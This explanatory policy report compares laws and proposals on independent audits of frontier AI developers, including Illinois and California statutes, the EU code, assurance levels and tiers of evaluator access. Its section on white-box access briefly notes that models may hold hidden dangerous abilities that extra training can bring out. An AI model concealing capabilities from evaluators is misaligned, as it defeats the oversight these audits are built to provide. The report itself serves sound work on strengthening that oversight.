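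The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, an unregistered auditor can't sell or carry out the audits the law covers. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't look for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if another relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. The summary of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit, which does much less to stop auditors from favoring a company they hope to work for later.

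New York State's RAISE Act resembles the Illinois law but doesn't require an audit. According to Levi and colleagues, it covers similar developers but adds the condition that a model cost more than $100 million in computing power. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, as in Illinois, compared with 15 days under California's existing law on advanced AI.

The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. Developers that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, along with information and time. The European Commission enforces the act and can fine developers that break it, so promises under the code have stronger legal backing than ordinary corporate pledges.

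| | New York City (Local Law 144) | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813, AB 1405) | New York State (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a review | Employers that rely heavily on hiring software | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Nobody | Nobody | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models that sign the code |
| Who qualifies as a reviewer | An independent auditor | A competent third party with no financial ties of interest in either direction | Registered auditors from 2029, some with an extra state designation | – | Independent outside evaluators |
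| Who chooses and pays | The employer | The developer, whatever the result | The company that wants the audit, whatever the result | – | The developer |
| What reviewers can see | Data on whom the tool selects | Everything reasonably necessary | SB 813 sets no minimum | – | Whatever counts as "appropriate" |
| Who gets the report | The public, in summary | The public and the state, with redactions | The audited company | – | The developer, which reports to the Commission |
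| What follows a bad one | Nothing under this law | A possible lawsuit, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation | Possible use as evidence in a lawsuit | – | Possible action by the Commission if the developer has broken the act |

These laws don't require any American developer to undergo a yearly safety audit until 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a company that signs it and does less than it promised breaks no law.

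A federal law could eventually replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law or guidance document instead, if that law or document requires independent audits and incident reports at least roughly as strict as the state's own. The accord can't meet that condition while it remains voluntary. The proposed FRONTIER Act could meet it only if Congress passed the bill with audit requirements that strict.

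### What standards add

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accounting has established standards of this kind, but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for working with outside assessors in AI safety as only beginning to emerge. In 2028, one auditor could honestly sign a report after reading a few policies and interviewing three managers, while another could spend months examining the company's records, so readers would need some way to tell these audits apart.

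Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The levels mainly differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of a particular system. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, so it can support conclusions about that system but says little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and want it to become the minimum for advanced AI.
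- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and requires less reliance on the company's statements. It also looks at risks across the company, which makes it harder for a developer to pass by presenting one well-behaved model. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with fewer untested assumptions and a fuller examination of the company's systems and decisions. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at this level.
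- **AAL-4** involves continuous checking that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. It would let an auditor rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusions. This isn't feasible yet either.

METR's early reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied on the honesty of the company's staff and were far below AAL-4. A label on the first page would make this clear to readers who might otherwise notice only that METR agreed with Anthropic. METR's six embedded evaluators have access that looks closer to AAL-2, but no one can grade it until they publish something.

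An audit's level describes how much confidence to place in the auditor's conclusions, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could conclude, with good evidence, that a developer's security is terrible. Audits also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and people to stop relying on it when those conditions change.

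AEF-1 is more modest, setting minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of an outside evaluation. An evaluator negotiating with a developer can cite it to show what other evaluators have already agreed is necessary. Its access condition requires enough technical access to assess the particular feature being tested. That is sensible, but a developer and an evaluator may disagree about how much is enough.

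The word "appropriate" in the European code has the same problem. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes dividing access into three levels to make the term more specific.

At AL1, evaluators get "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought. They also receive a little information about the model. This level of access can reveal a lot if the developer turns off the filters and supplies a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

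AL2 adds "grey-box" access to some of what happens inside the model, which might include the probability it assigned to each possible next word. Suppose a model almost never writes out a dangerous instruction but gives it a 4% probability each time. An evaluator would probably miss this in a handful of answers but would see it in the probabilities. The evaluator also gets substantial information about the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 for releases with a large jump in ability.

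AL3 gives evaluators "white-box" access, which lets them examine all of the model's internal workings and train it further. A little extra training may bring out a hidden ability, so they can check whether a dangerous ability is missing or just hidden. They also receive comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested the model. This level suits cases where the model is a major advance or the decision to release it depends on the evaluation's result.

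The code describes appropriate access as "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but this is their own reading. If the Commission accepted it, a developer that offered only AL1 for a powerful new model could no longer simply call that appropriate. Reviewers also need time to use their access. Britain's AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and white-box access would be of limited use on that schedule.

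### Checking a company against its own promises

An evaluator with perfect access to a model may still not know whether the developer did what it promised. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes having an outsider check whether a company is following its own safety framework. The paper covers the choices a developer would have to make, including who does the review, what they can look at, how much becomes public and how the findings affect later decisions. For each choice, it sets out minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so that a company can start small. Such a review would have filled the gap that OpenAI's four studies left in November 2026.

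Illinois will in effect require compliance reviews, because its law requires developers to follow their frameworks and have an auditor check that they do. But developers write their own frameworks, so a strict compliance law may encourage vague promises. If a company promises to "consider" outside testing, an auditor can only check that it did so. A company that promises to delay any release until testers have had 20 working days takes a much greater risk of failing the review.

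The Illinois law limits this somewhat by specifying the subjects a framework must cover and requiring a developer that makes an important change to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Critics could then see if the developer had weakened a firm commitment. An auditor could also report separately on promises too vague to test, which the law might allow because it requires recommendations on improving compliance. Governments could also set minimum commitments, but they would need to know enough about AI to choose good ones.

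### Objections, and how strong they are

The objection with the best evidence is that audits can become box-ticking. New York City's audits produced tables of impact ratios that few applicants could find or use, and no one was required to act on a bad ratio. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of advanced AI could go the same way. They propose letting auditors choose their own measures and widen an audit when they find something unexpected, so that a company can't prepare only for the questions it expects. Illinois partly allows this, since it doesn't give auditors a fixed list of tests. But judging whether a developer has substantially complied could easily turn into a checklist, especially if the cheapest auditor gets the work.

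Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. Illinois exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and a developer above that line can afford an audit, even though thorough audits are expensive and require staff time to answer questions and arrange secure access. Duplication is a more reasonable complaint, because a company could face slightly different audits in several places. California has told its agency to accept work done for similar requirements where practicable. Charnock and colleagues add that agreed standards would save developers and auditors from negotiating every contract from scratch.

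The security risk is more serious, and it grows with access. Researchers have worked out details of a model's design using only the word probabilities that grey-box evaluators would see. An evaluator who has a version without safety filters could also misuse it or have it stolen. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk with methods that other industries already use, such as reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of everything a visitor opens. A developer can also let evaluators run white-box tests through a controlled interface without handing over the model. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use, so for now the deepest access depends partly on trusting the evaluators.

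Auditors can also end up protecting the company from the public. The first version of California's SB 813, according to the law firm Pillsbury, would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified their systems. Supporters could argue that this would persuade companies to accept voluntary audits. But it would also have given developers a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier.

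The final law drops that defence. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can give a company credit for a careful audit and still find it liable. It can also hear evidence that the audit was superficial.

Removing every protection also causes problems, as in New York City, where employers had good reason to hide bad audits. A legislature could prevent a company's honest disclosure from being used as proof of wrongdoing, while leaving the company fully liable for any harm it caused. This would reward companies for publishing audits, whatever the results. The law would need careful drafting, since a company might try to disclose everything damaging in one long report and then claim protection for all of it.

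The shortage of qualified auditors may be the hardest problem to solve by 2028. Illinois requires auditors to have experience working with experts in the safety of advanced models, and most of those experts work for developers or a few small nonprofits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could carry out an audit together. For instance, an accounting firm could check the controls while a specialist group tests the models. The Illinois wording seems to allow this, because an auditor can contract with experts instead of employing them.

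California's register could make the shortage worse if small research groups decide that registering isn't worth the trouble. Licensed accountants will be exempt from some of its rules, which may give large accounting firms an advantage over people who know more about AI. But few companies meet the Illinois thresholds, so a handful of good audit teams could cover them.

Illinois will also need its own experts. New York City's department missed most of the possible problems in audits that consisted mainly of simple ratios. Illinois officials will have to judge redacted reports on whether a company can control its most advanced models, and their office may have nobody who has tested such a model.
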